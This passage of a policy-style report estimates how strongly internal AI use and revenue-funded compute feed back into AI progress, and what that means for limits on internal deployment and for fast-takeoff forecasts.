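| Common limit on capability | The capability of every new model | Open, but only up to the limit | Open, but only up to the limit | Open, but only up to the limit | Applies only to companies that agree |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Whether training and internal use have stopped | Apparently open | Apparently open, for later use | Apparently open | Open |

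## How large the public channels are compared with internal use

Most of these rules would let developers keep selling their models and spending the revenue on chips. How much that weakens a rule depends on how strong the revenue loops are compared with the core feedback loop. Economists have a rough estimate of the core loop's strength, but almost nothing on the revenue loops.

### The strength of the core loop

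Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They estimate that ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points, and assume that algorithms ten times as efficient would add the same. As an elasticity, this is 6.5. They set the return to research at 1, meaning that doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency. They chose this value because efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year.

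With these values, the core loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. They start from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude gained about 16 points between then and Mythos Preview, and sixteen increases of 9% multiply to roughly 4. The strength of the core loop is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59.

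This could easily be too high. Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and their median answer was a fourfold gain, but Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. Even if staff did produce four times as much, research would speed up by less, because it also needs experiments. AI Futures Project cites a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI made research staff 1.7 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that is about 3% per point, which lowers the core loop to 0.22.

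We can also estimate the gain from spending. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that one extra ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The effect on overall research depends on the share of the budget spent on AI researchers, which would have to be between 30% and 60% for a gain of 9% per point. Developers don't publish this share. The share of OpenAI's research compute used by coding agents has increased 100-fold, which shows that it is rising fast, but it could still be well below 30%, since a rise from 0.1% to 10% would also be 100-fold.

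Newer evidence suggests a stronger loop. The calibration came out in September, before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who use Anthropic's most capable internal model say it makes them about 12 times as productive, double what staff reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which partly answers the objection that Anthropic simply spent more.

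*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's findings that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. It argues that each ECI point must now add more to research than it used to. But a core loop of 0.59 could already produce a speedup this large. By the earlier formula, a loop of 0.59 would eventually make progress 1/(1 − 0.59), or 2.4, times as fast, while a speedup of 1.7 needs a loop of only 0.41. Because the effect takes time to build up, 1.7 could be a stage on the way to 2.4, or to progress that never stops accelerating.

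METR's measurement is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the increase in pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method, and is 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

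Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much better models have become at real research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on the length of real internal tasks that its AI can complete 80% of the time. This length grew much more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts had implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. His evidence does not directly contradict METR's, because he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

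### Adding revenue to the estimate

Cunningham and colleagues list adding revenue to their calibration as future work. The figures below are this report's own rough extension of that calibration. They use the same return to research of 1 and elasticity of 6.5, and assume that experimental compute makes up 60% of research effort and human researchers the rest. The 60% is illustrative, though the paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. Usage data and AI labour bought with revenue are set to zero because nobody outside the companies has figures for them.

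If revenue rises by a fraction $r$ for each ECI point, the strength of the public routes is:

$$6.5 \times r \times (1 + 0.6)$$

The 1 represents larger training runs, and the 0.6 represents more experiments. If revenue rises by 5% per point, the result is 0.52. The table also shows the results for 10% and 15%, with each figure rounded separately.

| Feedback route | Revenue rises 5% per point | 10% per point | 15% per point |
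|---|---|---|---|
| Core loop | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Larger training runs | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| More experiments | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Total with internal use | 1.11 | 1.63 | 2.15 |
| Total under a complete limit | 0.52 | 1.04 | 1.56 |

At 5%, the core loop and revenue can sustain acceleration together, but neither could alone. A complete limit would end the acceleration at 5% but not at 10%, as in the earlier invented example, which happens to have the same totals of 0.52 and 1.04.

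The public routes are as strong as the core loop if revenue rises by about 5.6% per point. If the rise is between 4% and 9.6%, a complete limit on internal use ends self-sustaining acceleration. Below 4%, acceleration is not self-sustaining even without the limit, and above 9.6%, the revenue loops can sustain it without internal use.

The balance also depends on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, not threefold. That would raise this return to about 2.1 and the core loop to 1.23, enough to sustain acceleration on its own. The public routes, at 5% per point, would rise only to 0.73. If efficiency instead rose 1.5-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues find for small models, the core loop would be 0.22 and the public routes 0.40. The core loop changes more because it depends entirely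 on research, whereas the public routes also work through larger training runs, which a developer can pay for without new ideas.

Past progress provides a check on the elasticity of 6.5. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which should add about 10 ECI points a year, and a threefold gain in efficiency should add another 7. The total of 17 is a little above the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured at the frontier since September 2024. On these figures, larger training runs supplied more than half of the progress. METR's finding is about why progress has sped up since October 2025, so spending on larger training runs could explain most of the progress even if AI's help with research explains most of the recent speedup.

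### How much revenue a better model brings in

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, observe that the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, or about 15% per point. This would make the revenue loop extremely strong, because ten times the compute adds 15 points, which bring in ten times the revenue, which buys ten times the compute again. Larger training runs could then come close to sustaining acceleration without any progress in algorithms.

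The observation almost certainly overstates the effect of better models on revenue. Businesses take time to adopt AI, and many would have bought more of it this year even if the models had not improved. If the true effect is 5% per point, a gain of 15 points only doubles revenue, and adoption and other causes must account for a further factor of 4.7. If the effect is 10%, better models multiply revenue by 4.5 and the other causes multiply it by 2.2.

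The supply of chips also affects revenue. Anthropic's customers wanted more compute than it had, so each new data centre could raise its revenue without any improvement in its models. Money also buys the compute that makes models better, so revenue partly drives capabilities. AI Futures Project adds that revenue depends on profit margins and on how much compute a developer gives to customers, and that it may not keep rising by the same percentage per point. The group expects annual revenue growth to slow from tenfold to between five- and sevenfold, which would be 11% to 13% per point if capabilities kept improving by 15 points a year.

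OpenAI's growth suggests a lower figure. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in a year. At 14 ECI points a year, that is revenue growth of about 8% per point, before adjusting for adoption. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025, or about 16% per point. Some of that growth probably came from customers who would otherwise have paid OpenAI, which helps Anthropic pay for chips but doesn't increase the industry's total budget.

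A single launch is a more direct test, because fewer other things change in a few weeks. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. If the launch caused the whole increase, GPT-5.6 would have had to add three points at an effect of 10% per point, or six at 5%.

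The same report suggests that demand for the very best models was weaker. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, even though its best model was struggling to attract users. The suspension of Fable 5 may partly explain that difficulty, but the figures also suggest that much of the growth came from customers who were content with cheaper models.

An effect of between 5% and 10% per point seems plausible, though nobody has measured it. The revenue loops would then be roughly as strong as the core loop, or up to nearly twice as strong. In most of this range, a complete limit on internal use would end self-sustaining acceleration but leave about half or more of the feedback in place.

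Extra revenue may also buy less compute than the estimate assumes, because a developer with plenty of money can still run short of sites for its chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How quickly the gains return

A developer can use a new model in its research within days or weeks. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At that pace, improvements found with one model could quickly help with the next. Revenue takes much longer to help, since chips ordered after a successful launch are likely to benefit a model released 15 to 21 months later.

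Suppose a one-point ECI improvement feeds back into research every three months through internal use and every 18 months through revenue. As in Burtsev's model, the strength of a loop is the share of each gain that returns after one cycle. The table shows how many extra points each loop would have added by itself.

| Time since the first gain | Core loop, 0.59 | Public routes, 0.52 | Public routes, 1.04 |
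|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 1.26 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 months | 1.38 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| 3 years | 1.44 | 0.79 | 2.12 |
| 4.5 years | 1.44 | 0.93 | 3.25 |

Internal use contributes everything in the first year. The public routes contribute more than internal use from the third year onward if revenue responds strongly to capability, but always contribute less if it responds weakly. If borrowing halved the delay, the last column would reach 2.12 after 18 months.

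Outside research is harder to place in the table because nobody has estimated its strength and its delay varies widely. Three years passed between GPT-2's release and FlashAttention, but only two months between autoresearch and Karpathy's move to Anthropic. Including outside research would still strengthen the public routes, mostly after a delay of months or years.

### A fast takeoff or a longer race

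People who expect AI to improve extremely fast have good reason to focus on internal use. Lifland and colleagues now forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. If they are right, most chips ordered because of today's sales would arrive too late to matter.

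Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line also gives 2027, so their forecast does not depend entirely on further acceleration. But it relies heavily on METR's report, which surprised them. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup this large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. They published the new forecast quickly and warned that it might contain errors.

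Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but saw only the public version of METR's report.

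Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, expects progress to depend on money and customers for much longer. He describes a cycle in which developers raise capital, spend it on compute, earn revenue and start again. He argues that AI agents have so far improved small parts of the process, using less than $1 million of resources a day. People still decide how to use billions of dollars of compute, and they have to choose between competing projects. He expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

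Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also argues that revenue from customers eventually has to justify the cost of training. It adds that even if AI takes over 95% of research, the remaining 5% can limit the overall pace.

Writing before METR's investigation, Lambert expected 2026 to bring a huge step forward as developers applied AI to their whole workflow, followed by diminishing returns. A doubling of Anthropic's pace could be that step. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, which counts against his view, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. If Anthropic's pace stayed at twice the old rate through 2027, it would fit Lambert's view much better than Lifland's.

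### Whether a release speeds up progress at all

People have argued about the effects of public AI products since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Critics said the release set off a race, as Google and Microsoft hurried out their own products and investors put far more money into AI. Defenders replied that other companies already had similar models, and that society would adapt better if people encountered the technology early.

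The data do not settle whether the investment that followed ChatGPT sped up AI progress. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, long before ChatGPT. But each increase costs much more than the last, and developers might have fallen behind the trend without the money that ChatGPT attracted. On Epoch AI's index, reasoning models have advanced the frontier by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT. The investment boom could have paid for their development, or researchers might have developed them anyway.

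Today, a release could even slow the leading developer down by taking chips away from its research. This argument is strongest for people who expect a fast takeoff, since revenue from the release would then come too late to make up for the slowdown. The release could still speed up the leader's rivals, who can use the model immediately.

Whether public release is good depends partly on which danger seems worse. Cunningham and colleagues warn that during rapid acceleration, a small difference in skill between developers could become a very large difference in power. Releasing models narrows that gap and lets governments and other institutions use the same technology, which Technologik considers one of the best ways to prepare for what is coming. AI Futures Project is more worried about the developers who are behind. It wants US developers to slow down partly because Chinese companies would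 then have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.
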